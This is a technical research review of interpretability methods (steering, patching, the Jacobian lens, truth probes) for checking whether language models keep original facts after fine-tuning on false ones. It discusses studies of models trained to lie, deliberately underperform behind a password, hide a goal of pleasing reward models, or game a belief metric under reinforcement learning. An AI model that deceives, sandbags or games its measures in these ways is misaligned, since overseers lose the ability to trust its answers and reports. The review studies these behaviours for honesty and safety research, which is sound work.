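If a researcher chooses an intervention's strength using the same questions that measure its success, the result will look better than it is. Suppose an intervention only disturbs the model at random, and each setting has a 5% chance of bringing "Canberra" to the top. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the best has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of appearing to restore the answer, if the settings act independently. Choosing among directions and layers as well increases this bias. Researchers can avoid it by making all these choices on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

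Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to find their features, tune the strengths and measure the effects. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, their four most important features still ranked among the top 100, so the ranking didn't depend entirely on the test prompts, although the strengths and the final choice of features did.

Another safeguard is to search as hard with control directions as with the directions being tested. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered aligned models with 50 random features per model at several strengths and kept the best result for each feature. In the three models with reported figures, random features produced misaligned replies 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. Picking the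 best strength can't explain that gap, because both groups got the same search.

### Patching between two models

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, and the model then computes the rest of the second run. In the older form, both runs use the same model but different prompts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) took activations from a prompt about a person the model could recall facts about and put them into a run about a person it could not. The score was the patched run's logit for the Lakers, the first person's team, minus its logit for the Warriors, divided by the same difference in the first person's original run.

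The same score works for a changed fact. In the invented example, the base model's logit for "Canberra" is 3 higher than its logit for "Sydney", and the suppressed model's is 3 lower, so the suppressed model scores −3/3 = −1. If a patch raises the suppressed model's difference from −3 to 1.5, the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the model answers "Canberra" again.

Copying activations from a run that succeeds into one that fails is called denoising. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) treats recovery after such a patch as evidence that the patched part is sufficient for the task. That part is sufficient only together with the rest of the network, which still has to turn the patched activation into an answer.

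*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which keeps the prompt fixed and takes the activations from a different model. The models had to name the object in one of seven boxes described in the prompt. Llama-7B got 66% of the answers right, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model. The same heads accounted for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance.

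They then ran Llama-7B and replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Replacing those of heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably. So fine-tuning mostly improved how well the model used a mechanism it already had, and the two models' activations were similar enough for Llama-7B to use the fine-tuned model's.

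When fine-tuning has taught a model a false fact, patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model can show which activations are enough to produce "Sydney". The patch transfers only the new answer, so a researcher can use it to choose which layers and tokens to ablate later.

Patching from the base model into the fine-tuned model can show where undoing the change is enough to bring "Canberra" back. This patch is answer-bearing, but how much of the answer it supplies depends on its position. A patch at the last layer and last token contains the finished answer. At the word "Australia" in an early layer, the patch may carry little more than the identity of the country, leaving the later fine-tuned layers to retrieve the capital. If they then produce "Canberra", they probably still contain what is needed to recall it. Prakash and colleagues patched only into the base model, and their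 task drew on information in the prompt, so their results don't show how often this would work for a stored fact.

Patching can also identify a component that only passes the answer along. Suppose an MLP in layer 12 writes "Sydney" and an attention head in layer 20 carries it to the end of the question. Patching either activation could change the answer, though only the MLP is the source. To tell the two apart, *Weight Patching* (2026) patches weights to find the component that wrote a signal. It uses cross-model activation patching, again from a specialised model into its base, to follow the signal from there.

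### The Jacobian lens

To ablate an answer, a researcher needs a direction for that answer in the middle of the model. The logit lens ignores the layers that remain. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, allows for them with J_ℓ, the matrix that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses to estimate how a shift at layer ℓ changes the final vector. If w_t is the final direction for token t, its direction at layer ℓ is

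v_ℓ,t = J_ℓᵀ w_t

and the lens scores the token by v_ℓ,t·h_ℓ.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the final direction for "Canberra" is (1, 0), and the activation at some layer is (0, 2). The logit lens gives a score of 0. If J_ℓ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), the later layers add half of the second number to the first. The direction for "Canberra" at this layer is then (1, 0.5), and the score is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The lens therefore detects support for "Canberra" that the logit lens does not. But J_ℓ is an average over many texts, so the estimate may be poor for any particular question.

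### Correcting false premises in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) used this lens to find and ablate false answers in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. Because the falsehoods came from the prompts rather than from fine-tuning, the weights that held the true facts were unchanged. This makes it an easier case than the Sydney model.

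Minerva answered 125 prompts, five for each of 25 facts, and got 29 wrong. The five prompts for each fact all contained the same falsehood. Eighteen of the errors came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted while asking about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. The other four kinds of prompt stated the falsehood more openly and led to between one and four errors each.

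In 25 of the 29 errors, the lens ranked the true word among its top ten at some layer from 19 to 29. The logit lens did so in 21. For the 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà ablated the direction of the false word, here "London", at every token in all eleven layers. They also ablated several control directions.

| Direction ablated | Answers changed, of 25 | Answers corrected, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 | 11 |
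| Random direction | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| True word | 12 | 0 |
| Truth probe | 3 | 0 |

Ablating the false word also partly corrected five answers, left six as wrong as before and made three worse. The answer about London was one of the three that got worse, and the ablation didn't fully correct the answer to either of the other two questions about capitals.

Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. For the other directions, Davide and Collovà relied on an automatic search for the true word. On whether ablating the false word had corrected an answer, the two judges agreed in 84% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

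κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

One judge counted 13 corrections and the other 11, so the agreement expected by chance is (13 × 11 + 12 × 14)/25², or about 0.50. This gives κ = (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt about individual answers. After settling their disagreements, the judges counted 11 corrections.

If the false word's direction were no better than the random one, the chance of all 11 differences favouring the same side would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. This calculation assumes the prompts are independent, but four of the 11 corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys rather than the liver filter the blood. The difference is probably real, but the 44% success rate is very uncertain and applies mainly to falsehoods that a prompt takes for granted.

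The controls are also fairly weak. Davide and Collovà argue that disturbance alone can't explain the corrections, because ablating the true word disturbed the model about as much as ablating the false one. But ablating the true word changed only 12 answers, compared with 22 for the false word, and removing "Paris" was unlikely to make the model answer "Paris". Ablating another plausible wrong answer, such as "Rome", would have been a better control. It would also help to know what happens if the researcher blocks the model from outputting "London" without changing its activations.

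A second experiment confirmed that the ablation removes the intended word. On 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, ablating the true word removed it from 99 answers, while ablating a random direction removed it from three. The sentences around the missing word usually stayed intact.

The Jacobian lens was more useful for finding the true word than for restoring it. By the automatic count, ablating its direction for the false word restored the true word in 13 cases, compared with 12 for the logit lens's direction.

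### Why ablating the truth probe corrected nothing

The truth probe in the table is a linear classifier that Davide and Collovà trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, half with a true premise and half with a false one. At layer 10, it classified 77% of held-out prompts correctly, but ablating its direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that a direction can indicate whether a premise is false without controlling what the model writes.

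That is possible, but this test doesn't establish it. It ablated the probe's direction in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate. Removing the signal that a premise is false also seems unlikely to make a model correct the premise. A better test would be to strengthen the signal by steering along the direction, starting near layer 10.

In other settings, directions found by probes can affect a model's output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of letters generated by a random process with hidden states. Linear probes could read the probability of each hidden state from the activations. Replacing the part of the activations that the probes read with values for an unrelated point made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting appropriate values largely preserved them.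 These replacements tested whether the probes' directions affect the output, which probe accuracy alone doesn't show.

### Restoring a general manner of answering

Researchers have had more success in reversing emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, then narrowed these down to ten by steering. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such replies.

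Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach on smaller open models and give figures for individual features. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a larger one. The table shows the share of misaligned replies. The comparison model was trained on good medical advice in the first three rows and is the original model in the last.

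| Model and harmful training | Direction added | Before | After | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical advice | Claims about being an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% | 0.42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical advice | Safety and consent warnings | 20.74% | 2.50% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medical advice | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, financial advice | Honesty | 40.7% | 20.8% | 0% |

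All four interventions add something that favours good behaviour, so the improvement may come from what they add. The honesty direction did more than undo the fine-tuning. The 70B model scored 56.3% on an honesty test before fine-tuning and 46.2% after, but 74.6% with the steering shown here and 79.4% with another version. The steered model still gave many misaligned replies.

Subtracting a harmful feature is better evidence that the original manner of answering survived. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered misalignment to about 1% across models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. However, some of the features that most strongly induced misalignment did not reverse it when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues also tested random features only for inducing misalignment, so that test isn't a control for these reversals.

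A single direction may not work for every misaligned model. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed one by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on harmless replies from those on harmful replies. Ablating it also reduced misalignment in several other models, and the directions from different models were mostly very similar. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice significantly increased misalignment, while ablating that model's own direction reduced it.

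*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0%, compared with 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed. This shows that the persona directions matter for learning the behaviour, but not that removing them after fine-tuning would reverse it.

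### Why one fact is harder to restore

A general manner of answering is easier to restore than a fact. Thousands of replies would count as aligned if someone asks a model what it would do as ruler of the world, but only "Canberra" restores the answer about Australia's capital. If the fine-tuned model answers "Sydney", removing that answer could just as well leave "Melbourne" or a refusal.

The training also differs. Emergent misalignment affects questions that the fine-tuning never covered, so a shift in the model's general manner may explain most of the change. Subtracting that shift lets the model answer as it did before. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about Sydney trains the model directly against the fact that the researcher wants to recover, and the change may be specific to that fact.

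Wang and colleagues' work on re-alignment shows that a model's general manner can largely recover while more of its narrow training remains. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on good data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned replies to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%. But when they continued the training, the model trained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Similarly, steering could make the Sydney model sound honest and careful again without changing which city it names.

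### Self-repair and off-target damage

A failed intervention doesn't show that the original answer is gone, partly because later layers can undo the intervention, which is called self-repair. Suppose layer 12 adds 5 to the logit of "Sydney", and layer 18 adds more only if support for "Sydney" is weak. Ablating layer 12's contribution removes 5, but layer 18 might then add back 4, so the model still answers "Sydney" even though the researcher chose the right direction.

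Rescaling can have a similar effect even if no layer responds to the change. Before each layer and at the end of the model, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length. If that length is 1, the vector (8, 6) becomes (0.8, 0.6). Ablating the first number leaves (0, 6), which becomes (0, 1), so the second number grows from 0.6 to 1. If the second number also supports "Sydney", the ablation has strengthened part of the answer it was meant to remove.

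Ablating the same direction in every later layer limits self-repair, because the model can't write the false answer back along that direction. Davide and Collovà's ablation covered eleven consecutive layers and left only the last two untouched. But covering more layers increases the risk of off-target damage, which means removing something the model uses for other purposes. A model that can't represent "Sydney" in any of these layers will have trouble answering a question about the Sydney Opera House.

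Ablation can also weaken the original answer. Canberra and Sydney are both Australian cities, so their directions may overlap. If the unit vectors for "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, ablating "Sydney" from the "Canberra" vector leaves 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of its length along the original "Canberra" direction. That reduction could be enough for "Melbourne" to overtake "Canberra".

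The logits after a failed ablation can help distinguish these cases. If the logit for "Sydney" has hardly fallen by the final layer, even though the ablation removed its component earlier, self-repair is a likely reason. If the logits for "Sydney" and "Canberra" have both fallen, or the model has become worse at unrelated questions, the ablation may have damaged the recall of a fact that is still there. Ablating a narrower direction or fewer layers might then recover the fact.

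## Models trained to lie, withhold or adopt a false fact

A method's success rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a restoration can fail even when the original fact has survived. If an ablation brings back the original answer in five of ten fine-tuned models, the fact may have survived in only those five, or it may have survived in all ten and the ablation missed half of them. To judge a method, researchers need to test it on models for which they have independent evidence of whether the original fact is still there.

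A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that this makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. For most of the seven families of trained models they survey, there is only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, probably because their creators checked only the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models of their own and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

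### Models that still have the answer

The clearest cases of retention are models that give the true answer as soon as the circumstances change. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic assembled five such settings for *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). Two use an ordinary Claude model under pressure, and three use a model fine-tuned to lie or underperform.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it has the truth |
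|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Picks wrong answers when a question implies harmful intent | Answers the same questions correctly when they are neutral |
| Role pressure | Lies when its assigned role encourages it | Answers truthfully without the role |
| Password lock (fine-tuned) | Solves maths problems badly | Solves them well when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint (fine-tuned) | Denies knowing about an encrypted instruction | Follows such instructions in other replies |
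| Hidden goal (fine-tuned) | Hides that it tries to please the systems that score its replies | Has hinted at the goal under unusual prompting |

In the harm-pressure case, the same weights answer a neutral question correctly, so the model clearly has the knowledge. The evidence for the password-locked model is less direct. That model is wrong by default and right only in a special case, so it might have no settled belief about its answers. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed the model its own solutions, without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its AUROC was 0.87, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen false solution as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one 87% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also rejected 40% of the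 correct ones. The hidden goal is even harder to verify, because the only relevant knowledge is the model's knowledge of itself.

The team then tried to make the models honest without using any data that required knowing the right answers in these settings, so that the interventions could not supply those answers. The most effective single intervention was honesty fine-tuning, which trains a model to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception on subjects unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised the rate to 65%.

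Further training of any kind might make a model forget its training to lie, so the team also fine-tuned the models on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty fine-tuning clearly did better than all three.

To steer the models, Wang and colleagues subtracted the activation at the end of a denial from the activation at the end of a confession, and added the difference at a middle layer. This made the models more honest, but it worked less well than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the activations generally didn't help, except with the password lock. Random noise carries no mathematical information, so that exception supports the view that the locked model could still do mathematics.

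Earlier work on two of these settings also found that internal interventions can help. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the role-pressure questions, reports that altering a model's internal representations can make it more honest. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which introduced the secret constraints, found that techniques both with and without access to a model's internals helped auditors uncover its secrets.

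The best combination in the Anthropic tests reached an honesty rate of about 80% or more under harm pressure, role pressure and the secret constraint. It recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance with the password lock. Honesty fine-tuning reached 36% on the hidden goal, and prompting reached 10%. The lowest scores came in the setting with the weakest evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge, so the method may have had little to recover in some of these failures.

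### Censored models

A model trained to lie for an experiment may be easier or harder to restore than one that gives false answers because of its developer's ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers. On politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false claims. They sometimes answer truthfully, which shows they have at least some of the facts.

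The researchers generated 960 questions and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the tests. They preferred questions the model sometimes answered correctly over questions it always refused. This gives better evidence that the model retained the facts, but it probably also makes these facts easier to recover than censored facts in general.

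To score the replies, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a different model verify them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 26% of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it. Longer and more detailed replies also score higher on this measure, so the gain doesn't come entirely from the model making fewer false claims.

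The new facts almost certainly came from the model. The honesty training didn't cover the censored subjects, and training data generated by the censored models themselves generally worked better than data from Western models. Even training on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, made the replies more truthful, although training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. Putting ordinary, unrelated chat exchanges in the prompt also helped. Some of these methods therefore seem to work by disrupting the censorship, as we would expect if the censorship is easily broken and leaves the facts intact.

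Casademunt and colleagues tested two changes to the models' internals. They steered the models towards honesty with a difference in average activations, and they used versions from which others had removed the direction associated with refusals. Those versions had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair any damage, so the removal wasn't the only change. Almost every method tested improved on the unmodified models, but these two were less reliable than honesty fine-tuning, example exchanges in the prompt and sampling without the usual chat format, which did best. No method eliminated all the false answers.

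Removing refusals is of limited use when a model answers falsely instead of refusing. The team expected the method to do much better on questions that the models always refuse. The Sydney model names the wrong city instead of declining to answer, so it is closer to the harder case.

The censored models could also recognise their own false claims. When asked to judge one of its replies as though another model had written it, a censored model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. A truth probe trained on unrelated statements did almost as well for Qwen3-VL-8B but worse for Qwen3-32B. A probe can therefore detect knowledge that these models don't reveal in their answers. If that also held for facts changed by fine-tuning, a researcher could use a probe to estimate whether the original fact had survived before trying to restore it.

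### The margin for the truth

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used a truth probe in this way on models fine-tuned to state false facts. They used the probe to check which of 20 facts the base model, Qwen3.6-27B, represented as true, and kept 12. The other eight all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no original belief for the fine-tuning to change.

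For each fact, the researchers wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version of events. One question about Brexit asks for a long weekend in Paris, planned from London, including anything to sort out before travelling. The model then wrote its own training answers under one of three sets of instructions:

- For the true data, the instructions describe what really happened.
- For the instructed-false data, they tell the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, on the basis of a particular false claim, and never to admit that the claim is false.
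- For the immersive-false data, they describe a world in which the false claim holds, with its consequences, and tell the model that it knows this to be true.

The researchers deleted the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on questions and answers. Both false versions of the Brexit data treat Remain as the winner of the 2016 referendum, but they differ in how the model came to write the answers.

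After fine-tuning, the researchers ran held-out statements of the true and false versions through the model and scored them with the probe. They computed a normalised margin:

m = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by it makes the margin comparable between facts. Suppose s is 0.5, the true statements average 2 and the false ones average 1. The margin is (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2. If fine-tuning changes the averages to 1 and 1.5, the margin becomes −1, and the probe now scores the false statements as more true than the true ones.

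Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the fine-tuned model's margin its "surviving belief" in the true fact. The models all gave the false answer to held-out questions, so their answers alone couldn't show differences in surviving belief.

### Surviving belief and misalignment

The study was meant to explain emergent misalignment. Instructed-false models with a larger margin for the truth tended to show more emergent misalignment. The correlation was 0.96 on questions from the original study of emergent misalignment and 0.77 on a second set. The researchers propose that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert things that it still represents as false.

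The model with a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than its margin would predict. The correlation of 0.96 seems to exclude this model, because the paper later gives the same figure for the other eleven facts. Twelve facts are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If we treat them as a random sample, the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

The immersive-false data produced less misalignment than the instructed-false data on both sets of questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, it produced less on the first set and the same amount on the second. Immersive training also pushed most of the margins below zero, so the probe scored the false version as more true than the original. For most facts, a coherent story seems to have brought the model closer to replacing the original fact with the false one than an instruction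 to answer incorrectly did.

However, the framing had effects beyond the margin. At the same margin, misalignment rose more slowly with immersive data. For all seven facts the team checked, the instructed-false data also had more in common with sycophancy in the base model's activations than the immersive data did. The instruction to assert a claim without qualification may have produced a more compliant tone that contributed to the misalignment.

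A separate experiment in the same paper tested for retained knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking or sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the wrong answers ranged from Madrid to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". In mathematics, misaligned replies rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

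When these models wrote their own answers, those answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on. But when given a choice between the true answer and one from each level, the models still gave the true answer a higher probability. The researchers rotated the options through every position, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain this.

The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the probe separated them from the truth after fine-tuning. This suggested that the distinction was fading, although the same models' multiple-choice probabilities suggested that they had kept the true answer. Across the levels of wrongness, misalignment rose as the probe's separation shrank, but across the twelve single facts it rose with the probe's margin. The comparisons used different training data, and each may be right about its own case, but together they make it risky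 to treat one probe reading as a measure of whether the true answer survived.

The 0.96 and 0.77 are correlations between a probe reading and misaligned behaviour. The researchers didn't intervene on the models to see whether the true fact would come back, so none of these results is a restoration. They trained the models on question-and-answer pairs and haven't tested SDF.

### Truth probes on implanted facts

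Slocum and colleagues tested SDF and two other ways of implanting a false fact: a persuasive system prompt and the editing method AlphaEdit.

Their standard truth probe was a logistic regression trained on activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied it to questions about the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original statement as false. For the Sydney model, the probe would have to classify "Canberra is the capital" as false.

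Both SDF and prompting had high pass rates on most kinds of claim, but not on those that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. So fine-tuning can add a second claim and also make the model represent its original belief as false. This is the strongest internal sign in these studies that the new claim has replaced the old one.

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so they must still contain the original fact, and deleting the prompt brings back the original answer. Yet the probe classified that fact as false while the prompt was present. A probe reading therefore shows which claim the model currently treats as true, but not whether the weights still contain the other one.

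Prompted models and SDF models differed much more clearly under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what they really believed. This is a simple attempt at restoration, and it isn't answer-bearing because the instruction doesn't contain the true fact. Belief in the false fact dropped substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models. When a second language model argued against the false fact for four turns, the SDF models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to convince the other model.

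Longer reasoning didn't consistently help SDF models either, at least up to 1,200 tokens. In one example, Qwen3-32B trained on the false baking fact wrote that 350°F is the common advice, discussed both temperatures and then answered 450°F. In such a case, ablating the direction for 450°F might bring back 350°F, a claim that the model could still recall but had rejected.

### Probes that search for a difference

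The standard probe learns the difference between true and false statements from general knowledge, so it might miss some other sign that an implanted fact isn't genuine. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a sign with adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that weren't implanted. They trained linear probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. Including implanted true facts kept the probes from simply learning to recognise anything implanted.

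These probes identified most of the implanted false facts. They missed only some of the most plausible claims implanted with SDF, namely all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The later events aren't useful for studying restoration, because the base model had no original answer about them. The three earlier ones are more interesting because the model had seen contrary information during its original training, yet the probes found no general difference between true and false that distinguished the new claims from true ones.

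A model may still treat a false fact as true even when an adversarial probe detects it. The researchers examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting the style of the documents that taught the model the fact. For the Sydney model, a probe could pick out "Sydney is the capital" because the training documents presented it as surprising, even though the model fully treats the claim as true.

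The two kinds of probe therefore make opposite errors when used to check whether a model has kept the original fact. A standard probe can suggest that an intact fact is gone, as it did with the prompted models, while an adversarial probe can suggest that the model internally represents a false fact as false when the result only reflects something odd about the text.

### False facts in a tag

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) combines prompting with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge, including facts it had never trained on. In their scaling experiment, the base model followed an unseen false fact in 9% of its replies to simple questions, compared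 with 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

To look for hidden disbelief, they used the Jacobian lens to translate activations in the middle of the model into words. Their falsity readout counts how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens mean something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the count at the end of the tag, averaged over layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
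|---|---|---|
| Base model | True | 0.007 |
| Base model | False | 0.534 |
| Model trained by SDF on one fact | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Model trained by SDF on one fact | False facts it didn't train on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | False | 0.013 |

The SDF models registered false facts as false, except the ones implanted in them, so the effect of training was specific to the implanted fact. The prompt-conditioned model hardly distinguished true from false facts in the tag.

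A low count could also mean that fine-tuning had changed the model's representations so much that the lens, which Sutradhar and Roger had fitted on the base model, no longer worked. To check this, they fitted a new lens on each trained model and got the same results, with a difference of at most 0.004 between true and false facts in the tag. A broken lens is therefore an unlikely explanation.

A second check showed that the training had also made the models less likely to register false statements in the system prompt as false, even outside the tag. For a set of simple false statements without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the base model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Inside the tag, it fell to almost zero. Part of the low readout may therefore have little to do with belief in any particular fact.

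The original facts had survived in this model too. When the tag was empty or absent, the model trained at the chosen settings believed the false versions no more often than the base model did. The tests also used facts that weren't in the training data, so training hadn't worked against their true versions. As with the system prompts, a model can show almost no internal sign of disbelief while its weights still contain the original fact.

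### Training against a measure of belief

The prompt-conditioned model often mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen kinds of reply, to train it to act on the fact without mentioning the source. But one of their measures of belief was whether the model mentioned the source, so a model could earn the reward by learning not to mention it, without believing the fact any more than before. They warn that training against a measure in this way makes it harder to trust.

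In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model scored a perfect belief rate of 1.0 but wrote almost no reasoning.

The falsity readout wasn't part of the reward, so it is a more independent check. To see whether it matched behaviour, the researchers told each model twice that it was wrong. The base model, which had a high readout, held to the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model and 55% for the version with reinforcement learning. The version with reinforcement learning also gave up false facts more readily when their readouts were higher (a rank correlation of −0.37). The prompt-conditioned model showed no such relation, so the readout distinguishes between models better than between facts in the same model.

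The warning applies equally to restoration. If a researcher tunes an intervention until the probe margin favours the truth, that margin is no longer good evidence that the model believes the truth. The researcher would need a measure that was not used in the tuning, such as the model's answers to new questions or its behaviour when challenged.

### A testable prediction

If the margin for the truth partly reflects how usable the original fact still is, restoration should succeed more often where the margin remains. Instructed-false models should then be easier to restore than immersive-false models. The results so far loosely fit this prediction: general honesty training recovered many facts from the censored models, where a probe could still distinguish true from false, while asking SDF models for their real beliefs changed little. But those studies used different models, facts and interventions,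 so they don't test the prediction.

The data from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would allow a direct test. They cover 12 facts in two framings, which gives 24 models, each with a measured margin. A researcher could ablate the direction for the false answer in every model, using the same layers and tokens, and count how often the original answer returned. The direction would have to be derived from the false claim alone, because otherwise the intervention itself could supply the true answer.

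The fairest comparison would be between the two models trained on the same fact with different framings, such as the two Brexit models, repeated for all twelve facts. This would rule out the possibility that a famous fact has a large margin and is easy to recover only because the base model learned it from many texts. If the instructed-false model recovered more often in most pairs, the margin would be a useful guide to which facts are worth trying to restore. If the immersive-false models recovered just as often despite their negative margins, the probe would be measuring which claim the model accepts, as it did with the system prompts, and a negative reading would be no reason not to try restoring a fact.

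## What a restored answer is evidence for

Counting how often the original answer returns is useful only if a model that had lost the original fact would seldom give that answer. When a researcher intervenes on the Sydney model and it answers "Canberra", one can argue that the original fact survived, because the intervention contained no information about Australia's capital and the answer must therefore have come from the fine-tuned weights.

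The claim about the intervention is often doubtful. Even when it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can output "Canberra" without using stored information that Canberra is the capital.

### Four rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for a restored answer is that the intervention supplied it. Copying in the base model's activations for the question can supply the answer in a fairly obvious way. Undoing a ROME edit may supply it less obviously, since the edit itself contains a trace of the old value.

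The model may instead have inferred the answer from related facts, even if fine-tuning erased the original one. Suppose it lost the link between Canberra and the word "capital" but still knows that Parliament House and the High Court are in Canberra. Once nothing pushes it towards "Sydney", it can work out the capital from those facts. This is hard to rule out for a capital city because many other facts imply which city it is. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, and looked for facts that a model can't infer from others. For example, somebody with a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is could guess its founding date to within a few decades, but couldn't choose between 1948 and 1949.

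Blocking "Sydney" may also just make the model output its next most likely answer. A model that has not stored the capital will still output some place name, and "Canberra" is a likely guess. The controls for Minerva-7B don't rule this out, since none of them simply prevented the model from outputting the false word.

The researcher may have chosen the direction and strength because that combination gave the known answer. Trying 16 directions at 16 strengths gives 256 settings. Selecting one of them can convey up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information, and picking one name from a list of 16 Australian cities takes only 4 bits. So the answer can come from the researcher's choice of setting even if none of the directions contains it.

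### Two interventions on the same models

The invented logits from earlier show how much the result depends on the intervention. Each cell gives the logit for "Canberra", then the one for "Sydney".

| Model | No intervention | Take 5 from "Sydney" | Add 8 to "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 7 / 10: Sydney | 7 / 5: Canberra | 15 / 10: Canberra |
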